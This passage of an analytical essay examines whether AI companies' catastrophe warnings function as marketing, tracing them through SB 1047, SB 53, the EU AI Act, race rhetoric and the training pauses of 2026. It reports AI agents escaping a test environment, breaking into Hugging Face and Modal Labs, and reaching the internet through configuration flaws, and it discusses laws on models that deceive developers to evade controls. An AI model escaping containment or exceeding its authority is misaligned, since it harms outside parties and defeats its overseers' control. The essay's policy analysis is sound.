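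Defenders of the companies reply that if fear sold AI, every company would use it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has dismissed fears of AI taking over since 2016, and Yann LeCun mocked them for years as its chief AI scientist. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said he has never worried about the technology, and Nvidia became one of the most valuable companies in the world. Some defenders also cite xAI, but it is a poor example because Musk has warned of extinction for over a decade. The other examples show that companies can sell AI without alarm, but alarm may still help a particular company, just as one carmaker can build its name on crash safety while another sells speed. Anthropic, whose customers may choose it for seeming careful, could profit from warnings that would only embarrass Meta.

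The timing of warnings gives better evidence. If warnings were advertising, companies should warn most when they need money. Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace", his most optimistic essay, in October 2024, while Anthropic was raising money, and Amazon announced another $4 billion investment in the company six weeks later. Altman warned more when he had less to sell. His blog post about the threat from superhuman AI dates from February 2015, before OpenAI existed. In the autumn of 2023, when OpenAI had a popular product and billions from Microsoft, he said that he didn't expect humanity to go extinct and thought the world was heading for its best years. This evidence covers only a handful of statements by two men, and Anthropic's 2026 report shows that a large company may still publish alarming forecasts. A fair test would cover every public warning from each laboratory.

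The warnings are also older than the companies, so the industry did not invent the idea. This refutes the cruder versions of the marketing argument but not Kayser-Bril's, because he says only that executives took up an existing story. The sacrifices some people made to warn about AI also count against only the cruder versions. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose a fortune in OpenAI shares rather than promise not to criticise the company. Their sincerity is hard to doubt, but it does not show that their employers were sincere.

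There is better evidence that hope attracts investment than that fear does. Investors have funded companies that promised AGI but had no sales, and they have written AGI into contracts. To show that warnings also attract investment, critics would need to find investors who paid more because of them, or executives who expected investors to do so. A stock-market listing could provide some of that evidence. Altman has said that OpenAI is open to going public "at the right time", and American law makes a company liable for misleading statements in its prospectus, including those about its risks. If executives who speak of extinction in interviews leave it out of the prospectus, the argument that such warnings are marketing will look much stronger than it does now.

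## How imagined catastrophe enters law and state policy

Laws are in one way a better test of a vision's power than essays or funding rounds, because researchers can often find out who asked for a clause and when. Legislators leave a record of drafts, votes, staff analyses and lobbyists' letters. For AI catastrophe, that record starts with the one-sentence statement of 30 May 2023, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

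### From a sentence to a speech

The organisers wanted to change what people in authority could say. In their LessWrong announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they hoped to bring the risk "further into the overton window", the range of ideas a politician can voice without seeming extreme. *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety page that hosts the sentence, adds the aim of creating common knowledge that many experts take the most severe risks seriously. An official who worried in private would then know that others did too. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, went further in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), saying it was not too early to "set up institutions".

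Less than four months later, on 13 September 2023, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen (2023) quoted the sentence word for word to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address*. She called for a global panel on AI like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and announced that the EU would open its supercomputers to start-ups so that they could train AI models. She saw no conflict between warning of extinction and helping more companies build AI, because in her account the danger called for guiding AI development rather than stopping it.

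Bareis and colleagues cite the speech as a sign that the catastrophe narrative is already shaping policy decisions. The speech shows that the Commission's president had taken up the statement, but not that the statement changed the AI Act, the law she was promoting. She traced the Act to a promise made before she took office in 2019. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and negotiations over the final text were already under way when she spoke, according to Mangin in *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative*.

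The statement could have influenced the parts of the Act about large general-purpose models, which came later, although committees of the European Parliament had already voted for duties on the makers of such models on 11 May 2023, nineteen days before the statement appeared. The special category for models with "systemic risk" came with the political agreement that December. Showing that the statement helped produce this category would require notes or testimony from the negotiators. ChatGPT is an equally good explanation, since by then it had led most legislatures to look at large models.

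The proposed panel has a similar history. France and Canada suggested a body modelled on the climate panel in December 2018. Governments at Bletchley Park later commissioned an international report on AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The report and the UN panel both came after von der Leyen's speech, but neither clearly depended on it.

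The statement seems more likely to have influenced policy in Britain. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, shared it and said the government was looking at it very carefully, and he announced the summit eight days after its publication. The statement may have made the summit easier to justify, but his government had already promised £100 million for a taskforce on such models in April, and he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before the statement came out. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. A new government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but it continued to test models.

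Influence is easier to document when it can be traced to a particular person. Bareis and colleagues point out that in 2024 the Commission appointed Bengio, who had signed the statement, to chair one of the groups drafting a code of practice for general-purpose models. The finished code lists loss of control as one of four risks companies must assess. Even this isn't conclusive evidence of influence, because the preamble to the AI Act already mentioned problems of control before Bengio's appointment.

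### What SB 1047 counted as a catastrophe

California offers the best-documented case. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024, and the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, co-sponsored it through its lobbying arm. In California a sponsor is an outside group that promotes a bill and often helps to write it. The staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the statement to support the claim that regulation was "especially urgent" because of existential risk. The staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) then reused the passage in their analysis for a June hearing.

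Extinction had disappeared by the time the vision became a legal definition. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version that went to the governor, mentions it neither in its findings nor in its definition of "critical harm". To count as a critical harm, an event had to be one of the following, and an AI model had to cause it or "materially enable" it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
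- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
- other grave harm to public safety of comparable severity.

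The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Only the clause about a model acting with limited oversight describes anything like the runaway AI that Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared, but its threshold is far below extinction. NotPetya, malware that Russian military hackers released in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate, twenty times that threshold. A court needs a harm that it can recognise afterwards, and extinction would leave no one to bring a case. The drafters therefore replaced extinction with disasters of a size that insurers already deal with.

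The rule about which models the bill covered still reflected the older vision. The bill imposed duties only on developers who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million, or who spent more than $10 million on substantially retraining such a model. No known model was that large, and the committee's staff wrote in their synopsis that the bill dealt with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Bareis and colleagues quote this phrase as if it described what the bill required of companies, and they also misdate the veto by a month.

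The staff were less certain about the future than the phrase suggests. They thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and wrote that models above the threshold "may end up being completely harmless". They therefore proposed letting a new state agency revise the threshold. They also worried that, under the earlier wording, the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree might have escaped the law, because people can stab others without the help of AI.

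Before training a model of this size, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan that described its tests. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and from 2026 would have needed an independent audit every year. The state's attorney general could have sued, and employees who reported violations would have had legal protection.

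### The opposition and the veto

By Bustamante's count, the Senate first approved the bill 32 to 1, the Assembly passed an amended version 48 to 16 in August, and the Senate accepted that version 30 to 9. Supporters included research groups concerned with AI risk, such as Redwood Research, as well as California's service workers' union and the Latino Community Foundation. Most of the registered opponents were trade associations. One was the Flasher Barricade Association, a roadworks industry group. Its presence suggests that some opponents joined a familiar business coalition rather than acting on any view of AGI.

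Technology companies mostly objected to the bill. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta had sent Wiener letters of concern and that OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), Marc Andreessen's investment firm, wrote that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken America's global lead in technology. Some opponents accepted the bill's aim. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) agreed that efforts to promote AI safety "are critical" but asked for a veto, complaining that the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees".

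Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren raised a more technical objection in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats. She pointed out that liability under the bill would depend on tests to confirm that a model could not cause a critical harm, but developers had no standard tests for this. She also thought the bill prioritised hypothetical risks over demonstrable ones.

Supporters described the bill differently to different audiences. The committee's analysis referred to human extinction, but Wiener told the broadcaster KQED that the bill dealt with "harms that people are trying to perpetrate today", such as shutting down the electric grid. "It's not science fiction at all," he said. Both descriptions were fair, because the bill covered attacks that people already attempt, on the assumption that future models would make them much easier.

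Newsom (2024), California's governor, vetoed the bill on 29 September. He argued that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting or for something basic. But he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

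The veto is therefore poor evidence that the vision of catastrophe failed to persuade the state. Newsom accepted the danger but rejected this way of dealing with it. His message opens by boasting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he was presumably also thinking of the cost to the industry. He asked for rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI can do. That request is reasonable, but the strongest evidence would be a catastrophe, which makes the request hard to reconcile with his refusal to wait for one.

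### What survived in later laws

Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts for advice. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a different bill by Wiener. New York followed with the RAISE Act that December. The EU's duties on systemic risk had begun to apply in August 2025.

| Law | What counts as catastrophe | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack or an AI acting with little oversight | Take reasonable care, keep the ability to shut models down, hire auditors, don't release dangerous models | Vetoed in September 2024 |
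| SB 53 (California) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Close to California's definition after amendment | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| AI Act (EU) | "Systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | Test models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | Applies since August 2025 |

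The two American laws mostly require disclosure. Another analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that SB 1047 would have made developers keep the ability to shut down a model, while SB 53 at that stage only made them disclose whether they had it. The RAISE Act changed in a similar way. New York's legislature had voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill only after its supporters agreed to bring it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

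Between SB 1047 and SB 53, the catastrophe narrative lost influence over what companies must do but gained a little over the bills' wording, some of which moved closer to the language of researchers who fear runaway AI. SB 53 lists "evading the control" of a developer or user among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. Companies must also report some incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. SB 1047 would already have required reports of dangerous incidents in which a model acted on its own rather than at a user's request, or in which its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, escaped, but its list of incidents did not mention deception.

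The EU's definition is the broadest because it includes fundamental rights, so a regulator could in principle treat discrimination by a widely used model as a systemic risk. The EU's threshold is also a tenth of California's. The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities once its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations.

These laws provide much stronger institutional backing than a speech or a summit declaration. Companies have to file reports, officials have to read them, and breaking SB 53 can cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation. That is little for a company with billions in revenue, but a published safety plan also gives journalists, employees and courts commitments to hold the company to.

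### Did the industry write its own rules?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal case, and that firms often seek regulation to keep out competitors. Critics suspect the frontier AI laboratories of the same thing. If AI could end the world, governments might restrict it to a few trusted companies, and the companies warning of the danger would be the obvious candidates.

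The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, made this charge against SB 1047, telling the Assembly committee that the bill would "entrench the largest incumbent players". But the group's funders have included Google and Amazon, which would have had little reason to oppose a law that protected them. The bill applied only to companies that could spend many millions on training, and it proposed a public computing cluster for start-ups and academics. The June draft would also have required large developers to publish their prices and banned them from discriminating unlawfully between customers.

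Executives of OpenAI and Google had signed the extinction statement, yet their companies opposed or criticised SB 1047, a bill sponsored by the sister organisation of the statement's publisher. Meta, whose leaders had not signed, also opposed it. This is strong evidence against the idea that the companies gave the warning to obtain this kind of law. It is weaker evidence against the suspicion that they wanted a milder federal law and used the warning to gain influence over its drafting. Altman had asked the Senate in May 2023 for a federal agency to license powerful models, and licensing would have kept out newcomers much more effectively than SB 1047.

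Companies can also capture a law by weakening it, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls corrosive capture. Anthropic's letters are the best evidence for this. In July 2024 Anthropic told legislators that it did not support the bill "in its current form" and proposed amendments. A month later Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original and its own proposal. Legislators had removed a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. Amodei, who signed the letter, now thought that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain.

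Amodei wanted flexible rules because, he argued, nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, so a detailed law might force companies to follow bad ones. This is a serious reason, but it also suited a company that preferred to write its own safety plan. In the letter, Amodei wrote that stricter, prescriptive rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", once people understood the best practices. That period began in August 2026. If Anthropic supports such rules now, its earlier objection was probably about timing rather than a preference for writing its own plan.

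Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, praising it for relying on disclosure rather than the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." According to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, it was the first large AI company to do so. Anthropic said that it, Google and OpenAI already had safety plans of the kind the bill required and that some competitors did not, so the law put most of the new burden on those competitors. The endorsement is therefore consistent with both self-interest and a sincere wish for every company to have a safety plan.

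The AI industry is divided over regulation. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund of more than $100 million that opposes strict state laws on AI, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026) that OpenAI now wants binding federal regulation. OpenAI may have changed its mind, or it may still hold the position it took against SB 1047, since a federal law could replace stricter state ones. The text of the federal bill it supports will be better evidence of which explanation is right than its request for regulation.

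### Four strategies and 302 responses

Visions of AI were shaping policy documents well before anyone in government quoted the extinction statement. The evidence includes Bareis and Katzenbach's 2022 comparison of the American, Chinese, French and German AI strategies. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev's summary, all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, placed it in a long history of technological progress, and concluded that the nation needed leadership. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such strategies become hard to reverse because governments then need returns on their investments and have to fulfil their promises. Van Lente and Rip found the same cycle in research funding, with a company in the treasury's role.

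A strategy paper shows what a government announced, but it is weaker evidence of what the government then did, and weaker still of why. A government that had already decided to subsidise AI would have good reason to describe AI as unavoidable. Showing that the vision came first would require comparing spending before and after each strategy, or finding programmes that officials changed to match the strategy.

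Bakiner (2023) studied 302 responses to the draft EU AI Act. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, he found that companies, campaigners and other groups disagreed about what AI is, whether law can or should steer technology, and how far legislators should intervene in scientific disputes. They also disagreed with the legislators about what follows from AI's characteristics. The Commission thus had hundreds of rival visions on file, which counts against the idea that one vision captures a government. The study leaves open which of them mattered, but someone could find out by tracing each group's demands through the later drafts, as one can trace Anthropic's through SB 1047.

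Although neither study is mainly about extinction, both support the general claim that governments write policy with an imagined future in mind, and that they usually imagine other countries reaching it first.

### How danger becomes a reason to race

The argument for a national race to AGI has the same form as the argument for founding a laboratory, with a hostile state in place of the careless company. Its proponents reason that somebody will build AGI and whoever has it will dominate everyone else, so their own country must build it first. Warnings of extinction strengthen this argument by making AGI seem more powerful. In 2024, Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" combined the fear of extinction with the fear of a hostile state getting AGI first.

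In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned against describing AI development as a race. They distinguished three dangers. Talk of a race can make rivals suspicious and discourage them from cooperating on safety, even if nobody is racing. An actual race gives rivals a reason to cut corners. And the winning country or company may gain an alarming amount of power over the rest. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that governments describe AI as a shared project instead.

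The paper is a reasoned warning and doesn't measure the effect of any speech. The Cold War shows that such an effect is at least possible. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By September 1961 American intelligence had concluded that the Soviets had only a few long-range missiles, but the United States went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles. The false belief in a gap was hardly the only reason for building them.

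The clearest official example for AI came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI, which it described as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The argument for a race depended on China's government pursuing such a system, but the commission offered little evidence that it was. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, advised the head of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military. The commission cannot start a programme itself, so the recommendation shows how far the idea of a race had spread among officials rather than what the state did.

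The AI Now Institute blames talk of existential risk for part of this. It argues that such talk makes flawed systems look all-powerful and encourages the belief that America must keep them from China, and that this has supported increasingly aggressive export controls. The argument is plausible, but the timing weakens it. The United States imposed its sweeping controls on advanced chips in October 2022, before ChatGPT and the extinction statement, and justified them mainly by China's military use of computing. The institute's own history also suggests that rivalry between countries can drive AI policy without fear of human extinction. It recalls that the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a Strategic Computing Initiative in the 1980s, partly out of anxiety about Japan.

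Ó hÉigeartaigh was also leading an existential-risk research centre when he wrote against the race. So at least some people who feared AI catastrophe were trying to stop the race talk that AI Now blames them for. And in the fight over SB 1047, it was the bill's opponents who appealed to American leadership. Race rhetoric can draw on fear of AI, but it is at least as useful to people who want fewer rules.

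Bareis and colleagues blur this difference when they write that the ties between Peter Thiel, Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance have moved the existential risk agenda to the centre of American policymaking. Andreessen's firm fought the main bill that this agenda produced. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The grand vision of AI that these men brought into government was that of people who want to build it faster.

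### "Super intelligence" as a term of state

In September 2026 the White House began using the term "super intelligence", which had been associated with Bostrom's readers. On 25 September, after President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Four days later Trump signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with the heads of six technology companies, which NDTV Profit lists as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

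In the American account, both sides agreed to the term "super intelligence". Beijing said that it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement of 26 September, reported by The Express Tribune, uses the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference could reflect two imaginaries of the kind that Jasanoff and Kim found in nuclear power, with America expecting one decisive machine and China expecting a technology that spreads through the whole economy. It could also be ordinary diplomatic caution about adopting the other side's vocabulary. China's AI safety framework of September 2025 discusses the loss of human control, so the different name does not mean that Beijing dismisses the danger.

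The accord has weak institutional backing. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". SB 53, which never uses the word "superintelligence", binds companies far more. The Force has a head, but its importance depends on whether it gets a budget, staff and powers that would survive a change of president. The incident channel looks more substantial because it gives officials in both countries something to do. But it may have been prompted less by a vision of the future than by an event in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gave governments an actual incident to discuss.

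Bostrom saw superintelligence above all as a danger, and it is also unclear how much of that warning remains in the government's use of the word. On the day of the accord, the Associated Press reported, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, and he had said a few days earlier that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Outside auditors make sense only if something could go wrong, so the accord acknowledges some risk. But a government can adopt the term mainly because it wants to own a superintelligent machine. The next exchange with China is due by November, and its agenda should show whether the two governments intend to discuss losing control of AI or only their competition with each other.

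## When warnings lead to restraint

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own training and held back models, and both gave safety as the reason. These halts pose a problem for the legitimation argument, which holds that talk of catastrophe justifies the development it warns against. If the argument is right, warnings should lead either to no halts or to halts that leave the same companies in charge. That prediction is hard to disprove, because it fits both a company that carries on and one that stops for a month and then resumes. Under a stricter and fairer test, a halt would count against the argument if it seriously hurt the company, and would count more if the company let somebody else decide when it could restart.

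### The six months of 2023

In a letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement that May, but their companies kept developing new models during the proposed pause and after it. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July. Google announced Gemini in December and said that its largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests.

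OpenAI may have come close to meeting the letter's terms by accident. Altman said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, although it was still building on GPT-4. OpenAI did not say until May 2024 that it had recently begun training its next frontier model. Nobody counts this gap as restraint, and rightly so, because it would be restraint only if the company would otherwise have been training a model.

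In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the six-month pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the time well. He argued that the models of 2023 could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about laboratory research. But he also says that slowing down now would give society time to deliberate about how to use AI, and legislators could have used a pause in 2023 for that too.

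### A pledge to pause, and its removal

In September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, and to resume only when the safeguards caught up. The pledge appeared in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into levels of danger and specified the safeguards each level required. Because the pledge didn't depend on what rivals did, it was the best evidence on paper that a company could bind itself to act on its own warnings.

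Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 without that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The exception removes most of the pledge's value, because it applies in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners. The reasoning is the founders' old argument that stopping would only hand the technology to somebody less careful.

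Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, includes the change in a list of complaints that Zvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin also lists Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing and its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Zvi accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of these decisions.

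The pledge was a poor predictor of what Anthropic did. Nine months after dropping it, the company delayed a major training run, though no written promise required the delay.

### From the employees' letter to Trump's refusal

Anthropic's position had started to shift by June 2026, when it published "When AI builds itself". In it, the company said the world would benefit from having a way to "slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced AI (quoted in Financial Express, *Anthropic warns 'self-improving AI' could arrive sooner than expected*). On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs.

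A week later, on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but did not ask for a slowdown itself, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The signatories included senior executives, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, so the letter was not a staff revolt against management. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, but committed itself to very little by placing the need for pacing "at some point in the future", in a statement reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

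Amodei went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he said companies must improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each laboratory with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments seek a deal with authoritarian states. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Any slowdown depended on rivals, an antitrust exemption and foreign governments.

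Altman promised to match the evaluators, and Musk also supported Amodei. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

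The laboratories' warnings do not always steer the state. The heads of several leading companies asked for a slower pace, and Trump refused. His refusal also left those companies in charge by default, because the parts of Amodei's plan that needed a government could not go ahead. The voluntary White House accord later that month did not change that.

### What the companies stopped

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describe the summer's pauses. The main accounts of the later pauses are The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. These sources refer repeatedly to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns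 from huge amounts of data, and reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards it for succeeding at tasks.

| Company and date | What it stopped | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release; its largest planned training run | Two weeks; until 28 August | Security after the Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Alignment and security work |
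| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date reported | Unauthorized behavior by the model |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | "A higher standard of safety" |
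| Anthropic, announced 30 November | General release of new frontier models | Until its tools for detecting misuse improve | The tools were not good enough |

Some reports treat Anthropic's two November decisions as one. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, but the delay applies to training a model that doesn't exist yet. The company also restricted its own employees' use of a finished model. Anthropic had continued to bring out new models in the months before it paused releases, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

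### Fear, incidents or exposure

A company might stop because its leaders share the fear of catastrophe, because something specific has gone wrong, or because it could be sued or lose customers. The companies' statements only partly help to distinguish these reasons.

OpenAI attributes its training pauses to incidents, and the timing supports this. Altman called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The September pause began when a research model exploited a configuration error. OpenAI then set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. In The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause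 over security concerns*, the company says it resumed on 1 October after making repairs and improving its monitoring and shutdown systems. It fixed the containment but did not claim to have removed the models' tendency to escape. Someone who feared extinction above all would probably have asked for more than better containment.

The reaction was so strong partly because of expectations about the future. Amodei himself says that the Hugging Face attack is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. It worried him because he thinks that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. A software company without that expectation would have patched the vulnerability and kept everyone at work.

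The fear had existed for years without stopping anyone. No laboratory paused in 2023, when there were warnings but no comparable incident, but two paused in 2026, when there were both warnings and incidents. This suggests that the incidents prompted laboratories to act on an existing fear, although the two years differ in too many other ways to be sure. In 2026 the models were far more capable and the companies had much more to lose.

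Legal risk could have led to the same decisions. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and a lawyer would advise such a company to stop until it had fixed the problem. The reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra are just as ambiguous. A model that exceeds its authority frightens people who worry about losing control of AI, but it is also a bad product that could get its maker sued.

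Restrictions on internal use say more about a company's motives. A company worried only about its customers would withhold a model from them but keep using it in its own research. Anthropic limited its employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, and OpenAI's September pause also covered internal use. These decisions suggest that the companies feared losing control of their models more than upsetting customers. They may also have had legal motives, since internal use can harm outsiders, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

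Anthropic's November delay is the hardest to explain. Amodei said that the company had acted "proactively", not in response to an incident or a credible suspicion of one. If he is right, the remaining explanations are fear of catastrophe and commercial or political exposure. Anthropic had raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the largest stock-market debut on record. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters that day. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. American voters had also turned against the industry in that month's midterm elections. A show of caution would have helped Anthropic whether or not Amodei feared a catastrophe.

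Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher after the announcement. Supporters of the marketing argument can fairly cite this, because Amodei had described his company's delays as "costly" and investors evidently disagreed. They may have thought that the delay made an accident or a harsh law less likely, or taken it as a sign that the next model would be powerful. But the rise doesn't show why Amodei made the decision. The minutes of the meetings at which Anthropic discussed the delay would be better evidence, especially if they showed whether anyone had predicted the market's reaction. January will bring a more public test, because Amodei has said that he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety. An extension while OpenAI was releasing new models would be much harder to explain as public relations.

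### Stopping the car or slowing it

Some who share Amodei's fear, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a halt instead of pacing. In November 2025 the institute's researchers published a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training, ban research that leads towards superintelligence and track the chips needed for either. Development could resume once people knew how to do it safely.

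Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would continue by default, with delays and outside checks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on other countries. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, would like Amodei to say whether he would accept an indefinite pause that included everyone. The answer would show how much of Amodei's opposition is about China.

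The practical difference between pacing and halting is large. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve the next one, and Anthropic will try 14 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, ran these numbers through a model of AI progress built by his group, the AI Futures Project. Its median estimates of the delay were:

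| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days in this model, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because other research continues, and Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* confirms that this includes smaller-scale research and development. The estimates assume that AI will soon do most AI research, so they carry little weight for anyone who doubts that. They are still useful here because Amodei shares the assumption, so by his own reasoning the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by less than a week.

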